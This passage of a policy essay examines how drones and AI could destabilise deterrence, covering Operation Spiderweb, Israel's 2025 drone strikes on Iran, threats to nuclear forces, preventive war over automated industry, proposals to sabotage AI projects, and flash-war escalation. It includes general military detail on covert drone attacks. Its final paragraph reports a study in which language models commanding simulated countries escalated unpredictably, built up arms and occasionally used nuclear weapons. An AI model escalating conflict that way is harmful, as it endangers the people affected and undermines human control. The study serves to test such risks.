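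The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, caused about $7 billion of damage and, according to OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025), eliminated 34% of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers. The confirmed losses are much smaller. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, counts 11 bombers and one transport aircraft as probably destroyed, based on officials' statements and analysis of satellite images. Some of the other aircraft may already have been out of use. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) notes that one radar plane in the SBU's own video did not have all its engines. Russia put the damage at $26 million, according to TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb* (2026).

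Even the lower count is impressive for the price. Ukraine used about ten drones for each aircraft destroyed, and The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025) puts the cost of each drone at less than $1,000. All 117 drones would have cost under $120,000, not counting the agents, trucks and 18 months of work. Russia cannot replace the bombers, because it stopped making both types decades ago.

The raid was less autonomous than some accounts suggest. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes the drones as remotely operated. The SBU said some of them lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, then exploded on reaching "a specifically designated target". TWZ could not confirm this. Even if it is true, people had chosen the targets beforehand, so the drones were semi-autonomous weapons under the American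 directive. There is no public evidence that they shared information or divided the targets among themselves, as a swarm would.

Russia responded by moving most of its remaining bombers to the Far East, which made its air campaign more expensive. A Tu-95 mission from Ukrainka now takes about 23 hours of flying, compared with four or five before the raid, and The Insider calculates that eight or nine such missions would use up an engine's recommended hours for a year. But the raid did not reduce the campaign. The bombers flew more missions than before, and the number of missiles and drones Russia launched at Ukraine rose from about 90 a day in January to 140 a day in August.

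The raid is strong evidence that hidden drones can destroy aircraft parked in the open. Because Russia and Ukraine had already been fighting for more than three years, it is only weak evidence that such drones tempt states to start wars. The raid also fell far short of disarming Russia. The Insider estimates that Russia lost about 20% of its combat-ready bombers of the two types, and the raid left Russia's land-based and submarine missiles untouched.

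### Israel's opening strikes on Iran

Twelve days later, on 13 June, Israel used a similar method to begin a war with Iran. Its foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, and its armed forces had prepared together for at least three years, a former intelligence officer said in Arab News' *How Israel used spies, smuggled drones and AI* (2025). Agents brought parts for hundreds of drones into Iran in suitcases, trucks and tankers and assembled them there. Teams then took up positions near air defences and missile-launch sites, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Ynet's *In suitcases and trucks*.

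In Ynet's *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals*, an Israeli official described three parts of the operation. Hidden, remotely activated weapons hit their targets at the same moment. Other weapons, launched from vehicles, disabled air defences so that Israeli jets could fly more freely. Explosive drones from a base that agents had set up near Tehran attacked launchers for missiles that could reach Israel.

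Warplanes then bombed nuclear sites and killed senior commanders and scientists. Iran took hours to respond, and earlier Israeli attacks had weakened its ability to do so, according to the Associated Press' *How Israel used spies, smuggled drones and AI*. Iran still fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel before a ceasefire on 24 June. No public count separates the damage done by drones from that done by warplanes. Most of the details come from Israeli officials, many of them anonymous, who had reason to make the operation sound flawless.

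Euronews (2025) reported that artificial intelligence helped Israeli officers sift the intelligence they used to choose targets, but there is no good evidence that any of the drones chose its own target. Teams in Iran and remote operators appear to have controlled when and where the drones struck.

The attack fits the threshold model better than Spiderweb does, because it began a war. The drones hit air defences and launchers first, which reduced the losses Israel could expect from attacking. But Israel might have attacked without the drones, since it had a powerful air force and had already struck Iran successfully in 2024. The operation was closer to a preventive attack than a preemptive one, though Israeli leaders called it preemptive. Its main purpose was to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and Israel published no convincing evidence that an Iranian attack was imminent.

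The danger of another surprise remained after the ceasefire. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 27, 2025* reported that Israel was preparing to resume attacks if necessary, while Iran was threatening retaliation and asking its citizens to report suspected spies. A government that has found a hidden drone base near its capital has good reason to suspect there are others. In the model, that government raises its estimate of the chance of attack and, unless it can protect its launchers, has more reason to fire them early next time. Iran was at war again in 2026, though disputes much older than the drones are enough to explain that.

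### The threat to nuclear forces

A first strike is most tempting if it could destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. For states with nuclear weapons, that ability depends on bombers, missiles in silos, missiles on trucks or trains, and submarines. Existing drones threaten some of these far more than others.

Bombers are the most exposed, because air forces often park these large, fragile aircraft in the open at well-known bases. CEPA's *One Year On, Ukraine’s Airfield Blitz Still Echoes* reports that attacks in the 2026 Iran war hit American tankers and radar planes that were also parked in the open. Concrete shelters would stop most small drones, and an air force can spread its bombers over more bases or keep some in the air. These measures are expensive but need no new technology. CEPA also doubts that Ukraine could easily repeat an operation as large as Spiderweb now that Russia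 is better prepared.

Many bombers can carry both conventional and nuclear weapons, so an attack on them can be misread. Russia was using its Tu-95s to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine a good military reason to destroy them, but they are also part of Russia's nuclear force. In a war between nuclear powers, a government that lost such aircraft would have to guess whether the enemy was trying to stop air raids or starting to destroy its nuclear force.

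Mobile missile launchers are easy to damage but hard to find. An hour after leaving its base at 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be anywhere within a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres, assuming it can travel in any direction. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and recognises vehicles up to a kilometre away on either side can search 200 square kilometres an hour. Twenty-five such drones could cover the circle in an hour, but if the launcher kept moving, the circle would be four times as large by the time they finished. Forests, tunnels and decoys would make the search harder.

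That search is practical for one launcher near the border, but much less so for a hundred launchers spread over Siberia or western China, thousands of kilometres from where most drones could take off. The drone attacks in Iran were easier because agents could place the drones near known launch sites before the war. A country with a few dozen launchers at a handful of bases therefore has much more to fear than Russia does, especially if it keeps them there until a crisis.

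Missiles in hardened silos are safe from small drones, whose charges are too weak to break the lids. Submarines are even safer for now. Some researchers argue that networks of underwater sensors and unmanned vessels could eventually let an enemy find every missile submarine at once. Kallenborn doubts it would be so simple, because the attacker would have to process data from a huge network and then strike each submarine it found.

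The attacker would also need to be almost perfect. If it had an independent 90% chance of finding and sinking each of eight submarines, it would sink all eight only 43% of the time. One surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Drones are therefore far from able to disarm a major nuclear power, but a government could still worry about how much of its force would survive an attack.

### Are some swarms weapons of mass destruction?

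Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, argues that armed swarms that choose their own targets belong in the same class as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He writes that swarms can kill on a comparable scale if they are large enough and that, like those weapons, they cannot yet reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians. A drone may confuse a rake with a rifle, or a farmer who owns a rifle with a fighter. Unlike those weapons, swarms kill with ordinary bullets and explosives rather than disease, poison or radiation.

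One objection to the argument from scale is that enough rifles could also kill a city's population, yet nobody calls rifles weapons of mass destruction. The best answer, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Kallenborn quotes, is that each rifle needs a soldier to fire it, while a few people could launch as many autonomous weapons as they could afford. The argument about civilians is convincing for swarms sent into a town but weaker for drones that attack warships on the open sea. Kallenborn accepts that the setting matters and that better software might change his conclusion. It is more accurate to say that some uses of swarms would resemble the use of a weapon of mass destruction than to call every swarm one.

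Classifying a drone swarm as a weapon of mass destruction would have legal consequences. Treaties prohibit states from placing such weapons on the seabed or in orbit, so the seabed treaty might cover underwater drones that wait on the bottom. Kallenborn also suggests that using such a swarm might justify outside military intervention.

He nevertheless expects swarms to make poor strategic deterrents. A threat to retaliate has to be reliable, and defenders can use guns, jammers, nets and other drones against a swarm. He reports that researchers had counted 537 systems on the market for stopping aerial drones. Defences do not always work, and he cites a model in which eight drones, four of them advanced, hit an American destroyer about four times. But a government that relied on a swarm to punish an attacker could not be sure how many drones would get through.

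This weakness matters for crisis stability, because defences work better when the defender expects an attack. Suppose 60% of a swarm would reach its targets by surprise, but only 10% would do so once the enemy switched on its jammers and moved its aircraft. The swarm would be six times as effective in a first strike as in retaliation, which would give its owner a strong reason to strike first. Nuclear missiles lose much less of their effectiveness when the enemy is on alert.

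Schelling argued that a weapon gives its owner a reason to strike first if it can destroy the missiles and bombers the other side would use to retaliate. A weapon that can hurt only people gives no such reason. Swarms designed to kill crowds alarm people most, and they would be far worse for the people they were used against, but by Schelling's test they are less likely to start a war between two armed states than swarms designed to attack airfields.

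### Do drones favour the attacker?

Political scientists have long debated whether particular weapons favour offence or defence, because they expect more wars when attacking is easy. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argued in 2017 that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable, partly because swarms would reward a surprise attack. Michael Horowitz was less certain in 2019. He agreed that the fear of losing quickly to faster weapons could push a government to strike first, but he thought commanders would hesitate to field weapons they could not control.

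Others doubt that drones favour attackers. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara and colleagues, examines the wars in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh and concludes that drones had not given attackers a general advantage, because air defences and jamming still worked against them. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn argues that whether attackers or defenders benefit depends on how armed forces use autonomy. Cheap drones can overwhelm air defences, which helps an attacker. But a defender knows the ground, can set traps for the attacker's software, and can often use simpler weapons that don't need to move.

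Much of this disagreement comes from confusing whether a weapon favours defence with whether it rewards striking first. A weapon favours defence if it makes territory harder to conquer, and rewards striking first if it destroys more when used early. Drones can do both. In Ukraine, they have exposed both armies to heavy losses when advancing across open ground, but they have also destroyed bombers thousands of kilometres behind the front.

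The two cases from June 2025 support the narrower part of Altmann and Sauer's argument, that surprise drone attacks work well against exposed aircraft, air defences and launchers. They do not show that drones make conquest easier, since neither Ukraine nor Israel was trying to take territory with them. They also do not show that autonomy explains the attacks' success, since people controlled most or all of the drones and both operations depended on agents who spent many months smuggling weapons. Even with more autonomy, somebody would have to bring short-range drones close to the target.

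A state can use the same distinction when it designs a force for deterrence. Small drones launched from a Taiwanese beach can sink landing craft but cannot threaten an airfield in China. Pettyjohn and Campbell want longer-range drones for attacking ships farther out, and some of these could reach ports and air bases on the mainland. Taiwan could program them to search only at sea, but China could not verify that, and new software could remove the limit overnight. Drone boats and sea mines would reassure China more because they cannot attack an inland airfield, whatever software they run.

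## Could a lead in automated industry provoke a preventive war?

A government can fear a rival's factories without expecting an attack soon. Today's drone plants expand slowly enough for other countries to respond, because people have to build and staff them. If AI and robots took over that work, output could grow much faster, in what some researchers call an industrial explosion. No such explosion has begun, but a government that believed its rival was about to start one might attack before the rival became too strong to resist.

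### Robots that build robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical production to speed up in three stages once AI can do most mental work. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its methods.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Factory workers would wear cameras and microphones, and software would use the recordings to advise each worker and reorganise the plant. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and that better organisation would triple what firms produce. Office workers moving to manual jobs might double the workforce. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold, but only once, because there is a limit to how fast people can work.

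In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. One factory would make motors, another machine tools and a third the robots that staff all three. Together they could build a second set of factories, without any single robot copying itself. Growth would no longer depend on the number of human workers. In the third stage, which relies on nanotechnology, far smaller machines take over production, because small things can multiply faster than large ones. This stage is the most speculative, since some bacteria double in hours but nobody has built a machine that does anything comparable.

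Davidson and Hadshar estimate the early speed of the second stage in two ways. The first uses American manufacturers' annual value added, which is about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of it went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years, and AI management might cut this to a year or less. The second calculation assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also need new factories, which take a year or two to build, so this method also gives about a year. An appendix to the paper, however, concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years".

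Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar answer from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. In August 2026 he wrote that existing systems were not close to this. With AGI, a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction time is included. The first doubling would take several years because today's economy has few robots.

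The agreement between these estimates is less reason to trust them than it seems, because both assume success at the hardest step, building AI that can control machines as well as people control their hands.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in the world's factories | 6 years, most recently | Observed |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars in periods of high demand | about 2 years | Observed |
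| Robots, once they can replace manual workers | about 1 year | Forecast |
| Output of a fully automated economy using 2017 methods | 1 to 2 years | Forecast |
| Robots, at the limit of technology | days or weeks | Speculation, based on how fast fruit flies and rats breed |

Growth could also accelerate, because manufacturers' costs usually fall as they gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. There would then be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings, reaching the same number would take seven years.

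One reason to doubt that automated industry could grow quickly is that it might run short of materials. Davidson and Hadshar point out that shortages have never capped economic growth for long, because firms have found substitutes or better ways to mine. Binder adds that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would matter little. But firms had decades to adapt during past growth. A material's price can also be a poor guide to its importance, as carmakers found when they ran short of magnets in 2025.

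Energy would probably slow the process more. In Binder's model, the first doubling of electricity generation takes about four years. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year.

Robotics could delay automated industry from the start, because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect, which makes them harder to automate than mental work. Binder replies that remote-controlled arms have done skilled work for decades, so the missing part is control, which AI could supply. He also argues that it would not matter much at first if robots could not do a few tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, provided that the workers freed from the other 19 tasks could learn the remaining one.

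### How quickly a gap could open

Suppose two economies start out equal, and one doubles every six months while the other doubles every two years. After two years the first has doubled four times and the second once, so the first is eight times as large. After four years it would be 64 times as large. If the faster economy doubled only once a year, it would be just twice as large after two years, so the danger of a preventive war depends heavily on which growth forecast is right.

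A head start has a more limited effect. If both economies double every year but one begins two years earlier, it will stay four times as large as the other.

A country with a larger economy still has to turn its output into military forces. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that twice a rival's GDP could bring a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. There is reason to be cautious about this claim, since the United States had a much larger economy than North Vietnam and still lost the war.

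The leader might not need to fight. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how one country could come to produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. This could happen if large economies grew faster than small ones. But the other countries could trade with each other and grow as a bloc, so the leader would first need to produce more than half of world output. The United States now produces about a quarter.

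The spread of technology is a bigger obstacle. Other countries would copy the leader's inventions, and the leader's own companies would want to sell AI services to foreign factories. Forethought concludes that a country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop this spread, such as much wider export controls. However, copying might not be enough for other countries to keep up. They could match the leader's AI models without matching its computing infrastructure or its use of AI across the economy, a distinction made in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Strict export controls would also convince rivals that they would probably get weaker if they waited.

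### Why a state that wants peace might attack

War destroys things both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a deal they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon explained why they may fail even if they agree about who is stronger and understand each other perfectly. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is stronger. This is called a commitment problem.

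Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for war. Two states divide something worth 1 a year, such as the benefits of a territory. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the war permanently destroys a share *d* of it. The declining state's chance of winning is about to fall by Δ. If it cares enough about the future, it prefers war now when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

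The left side is what it gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war destroys.

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war would fall from 50% now to 20% next year (Δ = 0.30), and war would destroy 20% of what is at stake (*d* = 0.20). Fighting now is worth an average of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 a year to the declining state. Next year the rising state could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year from a war, so it would accept no less in a peaceful deal, leaving at most 0.36 for the declining state. The declining state therefore attacks now, because 0.40 is more than 0.36 or, equivalently, because Δ(1 − *d*) = 0.24 is more than *d* = 0.20.

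Both states would do better under a permanent split of 0.55 to 0.45 than by fighting now, but the rising state would abandon the split next year. It could try to buy time by giving up everything in the first year. Keeping the peace would then leave the declining state ahead for the first 16 years, so only a government that looked further ahead than that would attack. Fearon's own version treats the damage as a one-off cost, and a patient state then fights over even smaller shifts in power. The rising state would later use its rival's fear of war to extract concessions worth nearly as much as the war would cost.

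If the same 30-point fall took 30 years, the chance of winning would fall by one point a year, and Δ(1 − *d*) would be only 0.008 for any one year. The rising state could then keep the peace with small concessions. Ordinary economic growth is usually slow enough to allow this, but an industrial explosion might not be.

We can apply the condition to industry by assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. If the two economies start equal and one grows to eight times the size of the other, the slower side's chance falls from 50% to 11%. Expecting this, the slower side would prefer war now if war destroyed less than 28% of what was at stake. Its chance can't fall by more than 50 points, so it would never prefer a war that destroyed over a third. A nuclear war between great powers would destroy far more than that. In this model, the more likely danger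 is a less destructive preventive attack, such as sabotage.

The historical evidence is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme before its first test in 1949, even though the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with.

In Fearon's argument, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later rather than an invasion, so assurances that the rival is peaceful do not help. Greater openness might not help either. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps argues that uncertainty before AGI arrives is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race could be safer. Openness could prevent a war caused by one side misjudging the other's progress,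 but a commitment problem can lead to war even without such a misjudgement. Brundage objects that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety.

Fearon's analysis suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting or giving away part of its new strength. For an industrial leader, that could mean sharing robots and AI with its rival, which would be hard to justify at home.

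### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of a preventive attack to keep the peace. If one state tried to use superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

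A rival would start with spying and covert sabotage, escalating to open cyberattacks and then to bombing data centres only if the project continued. To keep this arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and let others verify what their projects are doing.

The threat of sabotage is a form of deterrence by denial. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack that everyone can recognise, sabotage has to come before the feared harm. Bombing a data centre to prevent that harm would therefore be a preventive attack, with the same legal problem as bombing a half-built drone factory.

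Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* tests the argument with the United States as leader and China as saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These figures are his personal judgements, but they show how a plausible argument can be unlikely to work when each step is uncertain.

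Critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger sabotage. AI improves gradually, so the leading state could expand its project in steps too small to justify an attack. Delaney notes the replies that a vague threat can still deter and that a limited cyberattack can show what a rival won't tolerate. But an attack intended as a warning could lead to a much larger war, especially if it killed people on the territory of a nuclear power.

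A state could also protect its project by putting computers underground or spreading the work over many sites. This would be expensive and slow, and the rival could attack or catch up before it was finished. Robots would make the problem worse. Once thousands of factories could build more factories, attacking a few data centres might no longer stop the growth, so a worried rival would have reason to strike before then.

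Relying on sabotage also conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' aim of keeping criminals and terrorists from stealing dangerous AI. Sabotage deters only if AI projects remain vulnerable, so Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, and weaker security would make theft easier.

There is little evidence on whether MAIM would work. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so an attacker can reach such buildings. But that happened during an open war, and Iran was not trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

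Other proposals would give states less reason to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare defences that would help it avoid disaster however the race develops. In Powell's terms, resilience reduces Δ without requiring the rival to keep a promise, because a state that can withstand its rival's new capabilities loses less by waiting.

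### Would nuclear weapons still protect the weaker state?

A state might tolerate a rival with far more industry if it could still destroy the rival's cities after any attack by that rival. Existing drones cannot disarm a major nuclear power. People disagree about whether a much larger, AI-run industry could build weapons that can.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces at once or shoot down whatever was left, and it could not rehearse either task under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its launchers unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

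The blogger pimpale takes the opposite view in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, arguing that the technologies needed for such a strike are mostly known but too expensive, and that AI could make them affordable in the 2030s. In this scenario, the attack would come without warning in peacetime, when most missiles, bombers and mobile launchers are at known bases and only a few submarines are hidden. Missiles fired from nearby submarines could arrive in under ten minutes, while the target's leaders would need at least 15 to confirm the attack and order a response. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands on the ground would stop any surviving missiles. The leading country would need two to five years to prepare.

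Present defences are far below that level. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success, so firing one at each incoming warhead would stop about 24.

Even a much better defence would leave a serious risk. China has roughly 600 warheads. If a first strike destroyed 95% of them, 30 would remain. A defence with a 90% chance of stopping each warhead would have only a 4% chance of stopping all 30. At 99%, the chance would be 74%, leaving about a one-in-four risk that at least one got through. More factories can supply more interceptors, but having more interceptors does not prove that the system will work the first time it is used.

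*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile soon after launch would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors, because defenders have to spread them around the planet. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area. If every extra missile forces the defender to add 1,600 interceptors, a defender with eight times its rival's industry can keep up without greater economic strain than its rival only if an interceptor costs less than 1/200 as much as a missile. With 64 times the industry, the limit would be 1/25. An enormous lead could therefore matter, but the modest leads in the slower forecasts probably would not.

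*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between Fearon and pimpale. Nuclear weapons would mainly give the weaker state time to improve its forces. China could probably use that time well because it has its own AI industry. Russia has little AI industry, so its deterrent might eventually fail, and smaller nuclear powers would be even more vulnerable. Keeping missiles dispersed and ready to launch on warning would make a surprise attack harder but a false alarm more dangerous.

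Nuclear weapons do not protect a state from every kind of defeat. A much richer rival could make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, or outgrow the state economically until its government lost support. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 while it still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

An attempt to overcome nuclear deterrence could be dangerous even if it would fail. A missile shield would take years to build, and rivals would see much of the work. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that governments act on what they believe a technology can do. A government that expected the shield to make its missiles useless might attack the launch sites and factories before the shield was finished, even if its missiles would have got through.

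## Can opposing machines escalate a conflict before people can stop it?

A war could also start without any government choosing it. If two armed forces let their drones answer attacks automatically, a collision or a false detection could set off a chain of counterattacks before officers on either side understood what had happened. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war". In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said fighting too fast for people to follow was probably decades away, but competition for speed was pushing armed forces towards it.

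### How counterattacks multiply

Suppose each side's software answers every attack with an attack 1.5 times as strong. If the first attack has a strength of 1, the first reply has a strength of 1.5, the second 2.25, and the tenth about 58. At one reply a second, the exchange reaches that level in ten seconds. If each reply is instead 0.8 times as strong as the attack it answers, the tenth is about a tenth as strong as the first attack, and the exchange dies out.

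| Response factor | Strength of the tenth reply (first attack = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 58 |
| 2.0 | 1,024 |

One restrained side can stop the spiral, as long as it accepts doing less damage than it suffers. If one side answers with 1.5 times the force it received and the other with 0.6 times, force shrinks by a tenth over each pair of replies, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Experts who played a tabletop game about collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles took a similar view. Breaking Defense reported that they thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for such vehicles even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them.

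If the response factor is high enough for the fighting to grow, whether people can step in depends on the time between replies. With a factor of 1.5 and a single drone in the first attack, the 23rd reply would need more than 10,000 drones. At one reply a second, the two sides would reach that point in 23 seconds. If the drones in each reply had to fly for ten minutes to reach their target, it would take almost four hours.

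Most drones are slow enough for the second case. Machines can realistically reply within seconds by jamming, launching cyberattacks, or firing guns or missiles already in range. Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous automation in cyberwarfare, because logistics do not slow it as they do physical combat. A flash war between swarms is most plausible where both patrol the same small area, such as a disputed strait. But officers can lose control of even a slow exchange if jamming stops them from recalling drones already on their way.

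### What sets the response factor

Rules of engagement are the orders that tell armed forces when they may use force and how much. Several provisions together produce a response factor, though none states one explicitly. The US military's standing rules, whose 2005 version is partly public, let a unit defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The response may exceed the intensity of the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not go beyond what is required. A programmer has to express that limit in advance as a number or formula, whereas a captain can judge it from the circumstances.

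A rule that seems harmless can push the factor well above one. Suppose each drone has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and the rules require at least an 85% chance of success. The software must then send three drones at every attacker. If the enemy's software follows the same rule, it sends nine drones against those three, and the first side responds with 27. This can happen without either side intending to escalate. More accurate drones would reduce the problem.

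Sensor errors have a similar effect. If software counts 25% more attackers than there are, perhaps because two drones report the same object, and then adds a 20% safety margin, the factor is 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5.

The choice of targets matters as much as the number of weapons. An interceptor that only destroys incoming drones gives the enemy nothing new to respond to, so a purely defensive rule keeps the factor close to zero. A rule that also permits attacks on the launch site, or on the base that supplies it, adds new targets, probably including people.

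Commanders could also cap the automatic response, for example by letting a swarm launch up to 20 drones in an hour and requiring a person to approve any more. This would keep one side's automatic response from growing past the cap, whatever the enemy did. But an enemy who learned of the cap could plan an attack too large for 20 drones to stop.

Political pressure may push governments the other way. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine leaders who try to look tough in negotiations by programming stricter red lines into their drone fleets. One violation triggers an excessive counterattack, which crosses another red line, and leaders who want to stop look weak at home. The story is an illustration, not evidence that this would happen. But there is a real danger that governments will raise the response factor during a crisis,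 when an accident is most likely to start a war.

### The stock market crash of 2010

Scharre compares this risk to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices lost about $1 trillion in value within minutes and recovered most of it almost as quickly. A joint report by the two US market regulators that September found that a mutual fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already unsettled market. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

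High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, which pushed prices down further. Economists still dispute how much the fund's order contributed to the crash, but the feedback is well documented.

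The crash shows how programs that each follow their own rule can do great damage together. The fund's program used trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but other programs had made that sign misleading. A swarm could make the same kind of error if it judged the threat by the number of objects in the air, because its opponent's responses would raise that number. Testing one side's software alone would not reveal the problem, and enemies will not share their software for a joint test.

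The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system also stopped trading in a way that fighting could not be stopped, by automatically pausing the futures contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and its price began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at absurd prices.

The pause worked because one exchange handled every trade in that contract and could halt them all at once. No authority can do that to two opposing armed forces. A pause in battle also usually favors the side that needs to reload or bring up reinforcements, and a side that stops first may be hit while it waits. Losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed afterward, as some trades can.

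Governments have weaker substitutes, such as hotlines and ceasefires. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Officials would get a forum to share information about the systems they deploy. This information might persuade a government that an attack was an accident, but only after the machines had finished that round of fighting. The fighting could pause sooner if the machines ran out of ammunition or battery power. The market comparison is therefore better evidence of how a spiral could begin than of how fast or far it would go.

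### RAND's 2020 wargame

The research institute RAND explored these dangers through a wargame with human players in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game set China against the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where both sides had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published a move-by-move account of the game in December 2020.

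In the wargame, China announced that it would impose its will on the region. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched at first. Its AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, a move the American players could not understand. After the blockade failed, China sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

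RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The moves in its wargame suggest that misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The American players could not interpret a decision made by China's AI, and the Chinese side may have thought that destroying machines carried little risk. The Japanese and American players still had time to consider their reply, and they chose to sink a crewed submarine.

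RAND's players also changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve. This makes Critch and Tsimerman's story somewhat more believable. But China's failure to react to the exercises suggests that a rival may not notice such a signal, or may not care.

RAND judged that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. Japan and the United States had the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China, which controlled the pace. RAND also found that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones. This finding counts against deterrence by swarm because it suggests that a state shows more commitment when it puts its own people at risk.

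All this comes from one game, which cannot show how often such a crisis would end in war. The game did succeed by the standard of Yuna Huh Wong, who led the study. She said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that a good game raises questions about what happened and leads to insights nobody had thought of.

### Language models in command

Researchers can repeat a war game far more often if language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, replace the human players. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early experiment of this kind after Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing such models for military planning. They put a language model in charge of each of eight fictional countries for 14 turns, and repeated the simulation with five different models. All five models escalated at times,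 in ways that were hard to predict. Their countries built up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The experiment had no human players for comparison, and developers have since replaced those models.

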